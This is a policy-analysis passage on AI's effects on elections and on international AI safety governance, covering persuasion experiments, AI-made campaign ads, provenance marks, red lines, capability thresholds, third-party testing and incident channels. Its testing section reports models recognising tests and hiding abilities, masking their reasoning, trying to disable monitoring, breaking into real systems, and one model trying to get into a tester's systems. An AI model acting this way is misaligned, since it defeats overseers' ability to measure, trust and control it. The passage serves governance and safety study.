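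Finally, someone can dismiss real evidence as fake. In 2023, the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu dismissed embarrassing recordings as AI fabrications. Specialists examined two of them for the news site Rest of World and judged one to be authentic. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic on more than 15,000 American adults. Falsely dismissing a real scandal as misinformation helped politicians keep support among people who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had seen it on video. The experiments predate the spread of convincing AI video, so the tactic may now work better against video too. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that experts worry about voters doubting real evidence as well as believing fakes.

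### What a conversation can do

The evidence that chatbots can persuade people is strong. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved ratings by nearly 12 points on average. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

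Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people expected to be how AI would persuade, added less than half a point. Telling the model to give facts and evidence worked better, raising the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect of a small open-weight model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 to 9 points, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive model therefore doesn't need the help or permission of a leading developer.

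In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* on similar experiments with nearly 6,000 people before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters by less than 2. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. American voters may have moved less because they already had firm views of both candidates.

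*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively, in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Of the people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to a charity. When the researchers limited AI to short messages at human typing speed, it only matched debaters who had trained against it, so its advantage apparently comes from how much information it can deliver.

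Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 study, about 14% of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. At that rate, a shift of 13 points would shrink to about 2. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects on moral judgements that had not faded after two weeks, but the study had only about 50 participants.

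### What happens in ordinary use

All these studies recruited people for conversations in which a chatbot tried to persuade them. Sceptics have long argued that such conversations are rare in ordinary life, and a large experiment now supports them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service, had 3,160 Americans use it for four weeks, and then divided them at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

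| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support on a yes-or-no proposal | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for the yes-or-no shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. People who did encounter it still changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the service as more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that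 tried this would risk losing customers.

Few people ask chatbots about elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% were about how to vote. Simon adds that people distrust political messages, that these messages compete for scarce attention, and that misinformation was already easy to produce before AI.

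Earlier predictions of disaster also failed. The Social Science Research Council concluded that many of the AI threats people had feared before the 2024 American elections did not appear in large volumes, and that AI did not change the outcomes. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* reported that, a few months before the vote, four databases of AI election content each held fewer than 100 examples. These counts are weaker evidence, because researchers can only count the fakes they recognise.

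Velez and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that a company could not easily sway its users in secret by changing a chatbot's instructions. They chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, so a hidden campaign on abortion or immigration would probably achieve even less. But they kept the chatbot restrained and did not train it to persuade, whereas a company could make its chatbot less restrained and train it to persuade. The experiment also did not test fake recordings or fake accounts that start conversations.

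Small effects can still decide close elections. If one voter in 100 switches sides, the gap between two candidates changes by two points. If only a third of voters use the chatbot and one in 100 of them switches, the gap changes by about 0.7 points, which is more than the margin in some national elections. The experiment is not precise enough to distinguish an effect of that size from zero. Its results make it very unlikely that manipulation could produce a landslide, but they don't rule out that it could decide a close election.

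### The 2026 midterms in the United States

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found under $50,000 of such spending in 2024. By 11 October 2026, it had found more than $137 million spent on 220 videos made at least partly with AI (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). The total reached $187 million, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

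More than 70% of the 220 videos did not disclose that they contained AI content. In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) blame a patchwork of state laws. The true share may be higher. The Wesleyan Media Project explains in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) that it finds AI ads from news reports and disclaimers, and by watching for deepfakes, which are recordings that falsely show someone saying or doing something. It is therefore most likely to miss ads that have no disclaimer and that no journalist has noticed.

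Not all of the money paid for deception. Some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. Others went much further. In the Texas Senate race, Republican Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender.

Talarico won, and *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports heavy Republican losses across the country. But election results alone cannot show what the ads did, because Republicans might have lost by more without them. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar groups of voters who did and did not see the ads, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) describes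 a study in which consumers were more likely to prefer human-made ads, but people can dislike an ad and still believe it. The political ads also came from domestic campaigns, so they reveal little about what a foreign government could achieve.

### What lasts after the falsehood fades

False beliefs can often be reversed. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. AI's ability to persuade can therefore help to correct people as well as mislead them, at least if they are willing to talk to the model.

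The consequences of false information are harder to reverse when people act on it before a correction reaches them. A false recording that most voters would have forgotten within a month can change their votes if it appears the day before an election. Its timing can therefore make the harm meet the earlier test for prevention.

| Harm | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|
| A false belief | Often, if a convincing correction reaches the person |
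| A false claim in a chatbot's answers | Usually, but not in copies of the model that people have downloaded |
| An election result | Rarely, and only by holding the election again |
| A killing after a rumour | No |
| A loss of trust | Perhaps, over years |

Courts can occasionally order a new election. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, after intelligence agencies described a coordinated campaign on TikTok in favour of the winner, Călin Georgescu. Romanians voted again in May 2025, without Georgescu on the ballot. The annulment did harm too, because many of his supporters saw it as the theft of an election. In most countries, it would be even harder to annul a result after the winner had taken office, appointed officials and signed laws.

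In 2018, mobs in India killed at least 20 people after rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp. One widely shared video seemed to show two men on a motorcycle snatching a child. It came from a Pakistani charity's child-safety film, but someone had cut off the ending, in which the men return the child and hold up a warning to parents. The police and journalists explained this, but too late to save the victims. Making the clip didn't require AI, but with AI, someone in another country could make a new video for each town, in the local language, without finding suitable footage.

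Nobody knows whether lost trust comes back, or how much of the loss is due to AI. Travis Ridout, one of the Wesleyan project's directors, told Rogelberg that some voters may decide not to believe anything because they no longer know what to believe. Simon plays down AI's effect on elections but takes the loss of trust more seriously. He thinks careless use of AI by governments, parties and the news media could make people trust all of them less, and that people who wrongly believe AI has corrupted an election may trust that election less. Exaggerated warnings about manipulation could therefore also reduce trust.

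### Whether marks and labels work across borders

A provenance mark is information attached to a file about where it came from. The most widely supported standard, Content Credentials, uses digital signatures. A camera or AI program adds a signed record when it creates a file, editing programs add their changes, and the viewer's software checks that nobody has altered the record. The check works in any country, as long as the signatures remain secure. Some developers also hide a watermark in the image or sound, which is harder to remove than the attached record.

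These marks mainly help with files from people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. A foreign propagandist can use an open-weight model that adds no mark, or remove the record by taking a screenshot. Platforms also fail to pass the information on. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social networks. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, and they had to open the description to see the notice.

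The marks are more useful for showing that something is genuine. If an election commission signs its announcements, a voter or a foreign journalist can check that a statement about polling hours came from it. This would help people verify the few sources they most need in an emergency, but it would not expose every fake, because most real recordings carry no mark either.

Labels that viewers can see depend on national law. China has required visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content since September 2025. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) presents these rules as one response to risks that spread across borders. A label that one country requires helps viewers in another only if it stays on the content when it moves to a foreign platform. A label's wording also affects what viewers understand. Marketplace's *AI labels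 on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) describes an American experiment in which viewers who saw Michigan's label, which calls an ad "manipulated", mostly thought of ordinary video editing and did not realise that AI had made the ad.

People who understand a label may still be persuaded by the content. Stanford University researchers showed 1,601 Americans policy arguments written by AI, and labelling the author as AI did not make the arguments less persuasive. A label is a reasonable way to tell people what they are looking at, but it is weak protection against a falsehood that spreads in hours.

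Platforms can act against a falsehood wherever it was made. After the killings in India, WhatsApp limited how many chats a user could forward a message to at once, first there and then worldwide. The limit slowed true and false messages alike, so nobody had to judge which were false. Platforms can also remove networks of fake accounts on the ground that one operator secretly controls them, whatever they post. But a state's ability to enforce a duty to do this depends on its power over the platform. A platform may obey the EU to keep its European customers and ignore a small country where it has no office and earns little.

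Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it from any country, without the platform's cooperation. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so auditors who regularly ask the same questions could notice a change. Users can spot blatant changes without an audit. In May 2025, they quickly noticed when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Audits would work less well on private messages from fake accounts, because only the recipients see them.

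### The free-expression objection

A shared rule against false information would need someone to decide what is false. Many governments already use laws against "fake news" to jail journalists and opponents, and an international agreement would let them claim they were only meeting their obligations. Reports that later prove true can also look false at first, as can happen in an epidemic. If platforms applied one rule everywhere to save money, the strictest government could decide what people in other countries may read.

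American law makes such a rule even less likely. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about elections for violating the constitutional right to free speech. A treaty cannot override that right, so the United States, where most of the large platforms are based, could not accept a broad ban even if its government wanted one.

Supporters of shared rules reply that states can regulate how people spread information without judging whether it is true. States could require platforms to reveal who paid for an ad, remove accounts that pretend to be many different people, and keep provenance marks attached to files. International human rights law already allows some limits on expression if they are set out in law and necessary for purposes such as protecting the rights of others or public health. Such rules would have covered STOIC's fake accounts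 without anyone having to judge their comments about Indian politics.

This is a good reply to the charge of censorship, but it does not remove every danger. A dissident may need several anonymous accounts, and a provenance record that identifies the camera's owner could endanger someone who has filmed police violence. The Content Credentials standard does not require a creator's name, and a shared rule would have to keep the name optional.

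In December 2025, the EU fined Musk's social network X €120 million over misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and obstacles to researchers. Senior American officials called the fine censorship, although none of these violations concerned the removal of posts. Later that month, the United States imposed entry bans on a former EU commissioner and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Some proposals would go further than the EU's rules and make manipulation by AI a red line. They would have to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, and a chatbot that persuades people with mostly accurate facts would be hard to classify under any definition.

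## Setting shared limits and testing models before release

States can agree to forbid a kind of AI system, such as one that manipulates people, and still be unable to tell whether a particular model is of that kind. A shared limit prevents harm only if someone can measure how close a model is to it while there is still time to act. To write such a limit, states must identify the harm, define a red line against it, and find a capability threshold that gives warning before a model reaches that line. They must also choose tests and a safety margin, and decide who runs the tests and what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

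AI systems that do AI research are a useful example because developers, outside testers and sceptics have all discussed them. The fear is that a system will improve itself, or build its own successors, faster than people can check the results, until nobody can stop the process. Like a program that copies itself from network to network, such a process would be irreversible, and borders would not contain it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself, although many doubted that progress would become explosive.

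### Writing the red line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and participation. Although the aim is clear, the rule is hard to test because developers already use AI systems to write code for the next ones. If an engineer accepts that code after only a glance, it is unclear whether that counts as explicit approval.

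A limit can also be too narrow to prevent the harm it targets. If states forbade any system from scoring above 80% on a particular set of research problems, a developer could stop at 79%, or build a system that does the dangerous work in a way the problems don't test. One researcher in Field and colleagues' study saw this as a built-in conflict, because the more concrete a limit is, the less it has to do with the risk people worry about.

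A workable limit might bar developers from letting an AI system design, start and complete the training of a more capable model unless a named person has approved that training run. Inspectors could check compliance from the company's records, whatever method the system used. The rule would not cover a system that improves itself without a training run, for example by writing better tools, so states would have to revise the wording as methods change.

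Field and colleagues invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 25 took part. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviewees were divided over whether red lines are a good idea. Some expected verification to be "a nightmare" or feared that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Others said a line drawn too early would block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting on how far AI has taken over research.

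The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common each view is. The interviewers also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response when crossed, which is closer to a capability threshold than to a ban. The worry about timing therefore applies mainly to thresholds, which states can revise, and less to a rule against unapproved training runs. Reporting would help with either, but a government that receives a worrying report still needs to know what level of capability calls for action.

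### Where the proposals agree and differ

States first promised shared thresholds at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that 27 states and the EU supported the ministerial statement, and that 16 developers made a separate set of commitments. The ministers intended to agree on thresholds for severe risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, in time for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit ended without any. The developers promised to set their own thresholds and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Many have since published policies to this effect.

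IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes a fuller design, with early-warning thresholds set below the red lines. Models under a threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, which is a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the system is safe. Independent experts would then check the safety case.

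A year later, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 70 organisations signed it, according to The Future Society, a non-profit that helped organise the campaign. The text lists dangers from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment but does not propose a specific line. No test before release could show whether a model will cause mass unemployment. With less than four weeks left, governments have no such agreement. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports a new target from Guterres, which would give them until November 2027.

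Other groups have proposed which harms the limits should cover. The 2025 Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law, considered seven domains of harm, including loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. The Future Society's list also includes hacking, large-scale manipulation, autonomous weapons and dangers to children. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for China's World Internet Conference, recommends setting thresholds in advance and testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Chinese companies and institutes contributed to the report, which is encouraging because shared limits would do little without China.

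The EU has gone furthest in law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes its rules as of the end of July 2026. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must then assess the risks and test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. The EU's AI Office can investigate and fine developers, but the Act does not require an outside tester.

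A more detailed code of practice covers loss of control and help with weapons, and obliges developers not to proceed in some cases. But only the companies that signed it have to follow it, and following it does not create a legal presumption that they comply with the Act. The EU has also removed the European Commission's power to extend the code to everyone. The code calls for "state of the art" modelling of risks, but Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what that is. So a developer that sells a model that automates research in Europe has to consider loss of control, but largely decides for itself what level of ability is too much.

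| Source of the limit | What it limits | Who judges the model | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Severe risks, as each company defines them | The developer | The developer holds the model back if it cannot reduce the risk |
| IDAIS | Abilities close to a red line | Independent experts | No further training or release without an approved safety case |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | "Universally unacceptable risks" | Not specified | "Robust enforcement", not specified |
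| Qiao and colleagues | Widespread harm that is hard to reverse | Evaluators who produce comparable results | Developers keep the ability to roll back or shut down |
| EU rules | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Investigation and fines |

National rules elsewhere offer little to build on. Schwab and colleagues searched official texts in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, Brazil, India, Kenya and the United Kingdom, and had local experts check the results. They found 136 provisions on testing or verification. Six were binding, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, apply to the company that built the model. Of 183 provisions on prohibitions and monitoring, 127 prohibit something, but these restrict what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what AI can do.

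The study found that rules on loss of control are worded in four incompatible ways. For example, guidelines in India require human approval for critical actions, while the Australian state of New South Wales limits self-replication. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 include no way of detecting a breach. The EU scores best, as expected given that the study's categories come largely from EU law. The study also covers only legal texts, not what officials do in practice. Even so, states trying to build a common red line from existing national rules would find few that are compatible.

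### A threshold that gives warning

The red line in the example forbids an action, but testers need an ability they can measure beforehand. One common measure is the length of the tasks a model can finish, in hours of skilled human work. Suppose states judge that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete research projects that would take a skilled person 160 hours, or about a month. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed assumed that this length doubles roughly every four months. If governments and developers need eight months to put safeguards in place, the length would double twice at that rate, so the threshold can be no higher than 160/4 = 40 hours. If tests may also understate a model's ability by half, the threshold has to be 20 hours.

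Let *L* be the dangerous level, *r* the time needed to respond, *d* the doubling time and *m* the factor by which tests may understate ability. The threshold should be no higher than

*L* / (*m* × 2^(*r*/*d*)).

If the doubling time fell to two months, the same eight-month response would require a threshold of 160/32 = 5 hours, which would catch many harmless models. Institutions that respond faster can set a higher threshold. With a doubling time of four months, cutting the response time from eight months to four raises the threshold from 20 hours to 40.

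States would have to agree on the dangerous level by judgement and correct it as evidence comes in, because no formula exists for calculating the 160 hours. Engineers can estimate how likely a nuclear reactor is to fail because they can list most of the ways it might do so. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment.

The computing power used to train a model is easier to measure than the model's abilities, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. But it is a poor guide to those abilities, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less. It works better for deciding which models need testing than for deciding which ones are dangerous.

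### What tests miss

A test can show that a model is below a threshold only if the model fails some of the tasks. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, some of them about AI research. Mythos 5 solved several that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and the tasks were not hard enough to show the limits of its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. States that set a threshold therefore have to pay for harder tests well before models reach it.

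Tests of a model's behavior can miss rare actions. If a model tries to switch off its monitoring in 1% of runs, a tester who watches 100 runs has a 37% chance of never seeing it. The tester would need 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Customers may run a popular model millions of times a day.

Repeating a test does not help if the model recognises it, because the model can then behave well every time or hide an ability that would put it over the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Models can also cheat in ways that testers overlook. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its detection program misses some cases. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's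 testing systems.

Testers have often relied on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, which can reveal that a model has noticed a test or plans to cheat. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, examined how such oversight could weaken. In December 2026, the institute reported that it was weakening because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, are better at controlling what their reasoning shows. Other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. In the formula, *m* therefore grows over time, so a threshold that was cautious in 2026 may be too high in 2027 even if the dangerous level has not changed.

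### Who runs the tests

Developers know their models best and can test them throughout training, so any system will depend partly on developers. National rules currently rely on them for most testing. Schwab and colleagues found 136 testing provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and only 30 allow for an independent tester. After a White House meeting in September 2026, AI companies signed what they called a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

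Reviews of Anthropic's claims about research automation show why self-assessment is not enough. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic's August report included a revised threshold for research automation. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

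A separate METR review in October examined the risk of misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also thought the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards, and did not think the company's evidence was strong enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. A conclusion that depends on limited abilities goes out of date as models improve, so an approval based on it should have an expiry date.

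Preparing records for outside review can also reveal incidents that a developer missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its security tests and found three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth case while gathering records for METR, in a set that the first search had missed. A search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

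The value of an outside review depends on the reviewer's terms of access. For the October review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. For the November review, METR also received extensive private data. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether they affected the findings. Since 15 October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Rival companies will also accept the same assessor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

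Anthropic deserves credit for letting in reviewers who then criticised it. A rule that punished only the companies that disclose problems would discourage others from doing the same. But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, and government testers mostly face the same problem. AISI had tested leading models for two years by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), but it has no statutory mandate and depends on companies to submit their models. Eleven of the jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' study have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on what it finds.

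### When a model crosses the threshold

Suppose a tester finds that a new model can complete 20-hour research tasks. The model is probably still well short of the dangerous level, so it should not be banned, but the developer could have to notify the regulator, protect the model's weights more strictly, keep records of its use in research and let an outside team test it. As the model or its successors approached 160 hours, the developer would need an approved safety case to keep using them for research without close supervision. The case might show that people review every change to the training code, that the model cannot start a training run by itself, and that staff have practised stopping it. A training run that nobody had approved would cross the red line, and the developer would have to end it.

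For research automation, testing before public release comes too late, because a developer can use a model to build the next one without ever releasing it. Of the 20 researchers in Field and colleagues' study who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. In July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. Companies would therefore have to test a model before using it for their own research. For a model that helps people make weapons, testing before release to customers may be early enough, although publishing the weights still requires a separate decision.

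The rule also has to specify what happens when testers are unsure, as METR was in November. If the developer has to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, a finding that it plausibly has triggers the safeguards immediately, whereas the same finding triggers nothing if a regulator has to prove the crossing. Putting the burden of proof on the developer suits irreversible harm better, since mistakes on the cautious side can be corrected. It will also subject some harmless models to safeguards, which is a good reason to keep the first set light.

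Slow testing uses up the safety margin. METR published its November review 113 days after the date its conclusions about the models applied to. If abilities double every four months, they almost double in that time. Both testers and developers need deadlines, and a developer should not be able to avoid the threshold because the testers have not finished.

### Relying on other states' tests

Most states will never test a frontier model themselves and will have to use results from abroad. Suppose two national institutes each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, both miss the same model in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If they share methods, they may miss exactly the same models, and together they still miss up to 10%. Between these extremes, with an error rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between the two institutes' errors, they both miss

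*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

of dangerous models, or 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5. Barbados would learn little more from ten certificates than from one if all ten institutes had run the same tests.

In the earlier example of a release decision, the model had an 8% chance of being dangerous. If an institute that never raises false alarms passes the model, that chance falls to about 0.9%. An independent pass from a second institute lowers it to about 0.09%, but if the second pass only repeats the first institute's result, the chance stays at about 0.9%.

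Institutes can make the same errors even when they write their own test questions, because they may use the same software, rely on the same information from the developer, or give tests that the model recognises in the same way. Using different methods would reduce this risk, but states also want results they can compare. AISI agreed with Australia's institute in May 2026 to work together on good practice in testing, and announced a partnership with Germany in June. It has also published much of its testing software, which gives other countries tools they could not afford to build, but a flaw in those tools will affect everyone who uses them. A sensible compromise is to combine a common set of tests, which makes results comparable, with private tests that each institute designs itself.

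Two independent testers also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 5% of safe models, and a flag from either one blocks release, together they block 9.75% of safe models. It would be better for one institute's flag to start a joint investigation with a short deadline than to stop the release outright.

Under mutual recognition, a state accepts another state's test instead of repeating it. Aviation, one of the UN's models for AI, largely works this way, so airlines can fly the same aircraft in most countries without every country repeating every test. The US regulator left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and other countries, including Indonesia and Ethiopia, accepted the result. Crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people. European regulators then carried out their own review before allowing the aircraft to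 fly again. AI testing could easily develop the same weakness, with states relying on a foreign regulator that itself relies on the developer.

A state that accepts a foreign institute's test should at least know which version of the model the institute tested, whether the safeguards were on, which languages it tested in, how far its methods overlap with those of other institutes, and when the result expires. Developers may not volunteer this information. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give full safety documents only to European customers. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so customers elsewhere benefit anyway. They may well, but they cannot tell how much without the documents. A recognition agreement should therefore give every participating state the test results and the right to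 ask for a new test if the model behaves differently in that state's language or hospitals.

### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Developers want to protect their weights and training methods. Governments also have secrets to protect, because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain information that would help someone build one. Test questions also lose their value once published, because developers can train models on them. Testers can protect much of this information by proving particular facts to outsiders while keeping the underlying material private.

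| What other states need to know | How they could check | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use is the one the institute tested | Compare digital fingerprints of the weights | The weights |
| Nobody changed the test after seeing the results | Publish a fingerprint of the questions beforehand | The questions |
| People approved each training run | Inspect the company's records on its premises | Training methods and code |
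| The public report is not misleading | Have the reviewer state whether anything important is missing | The missing details |

A digital fingerprint is a short number that a program calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the number, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the number. Inspectors comparing fingerprints would still need some access to the company's computers to confirm that it calculated them from the model it actually uses. The inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention offer a precedent for limited access. A plant's owner may cover sensitive equipment, but the host state must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

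IDAIS also suggests mechanisms built into AI chips, which could one day let states check each other's declarations of large training runs. It points out that trusted verification has allowed rival states to reach agreements before. The chip mechanisms need more development, and states would have to be confident that neither the chip's maker nor the maker's home government could tamper with them.

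People who favour outside checks disagree about how much checking is possible now. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standardised safety claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

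Both can be right because they concern different questions. Inspectors can already check whether a person approved a training run and whether a company tested a model before using it and kept the required records. They cannot yet confirm that the resulting model is safe. An early agreement could therefore require the steps that inspectors can check and let states accept each other's findings on them, while leaving each state free to reject a foreign institute's judgement that a model is safe.

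## Warning other states and containing an incident

Tests before release will miss some dangerous models, and people will misuse others that passed. Once harm has begun, an affected state needs early warning and someone who can stop the system. A procedure for providing both has six steps: detect the event, classify it, notify the states it could reach, confirm what happened, contain it and share the lessons. No group of states has adopted such a procedure for AI, but rules from health, nuclear safety and cybersecurity suggest workable ways to design most of it.

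| Step | What states have to decide | A workable default |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Who has to look, and how often | Developers check their agents' records daily; victims and researchers can report too |
| Classify | Which events count | A few yes-or-no questions that also catch near misses |
| Notify | Who hears, and how soon | A contact point in every state at risk, within hours |
| Confirm | Who answers questions | The developer's home state, within 24 hours |
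| Contain | Who can order a halt, and for how long | The developer, its home state or the buyer state, for a limited period |
| Share lessons | What becomes public | An account without names or attack methods, within two months |

The steps overlap in practice. A government that waits for confirmation before it warns anyone may warn them too late.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China came closest to such an arrangement in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. China's foreign ministry described a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents in a one-page statement with few details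 (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The two governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits that would meet in November.

The United States and China used different names for the dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The difference could matter in an emergency. If a small, cheap model broke into a hospital's computer systems, that would plainly be an AI incident, but an American official might doubt that the model counted as super intelligence.

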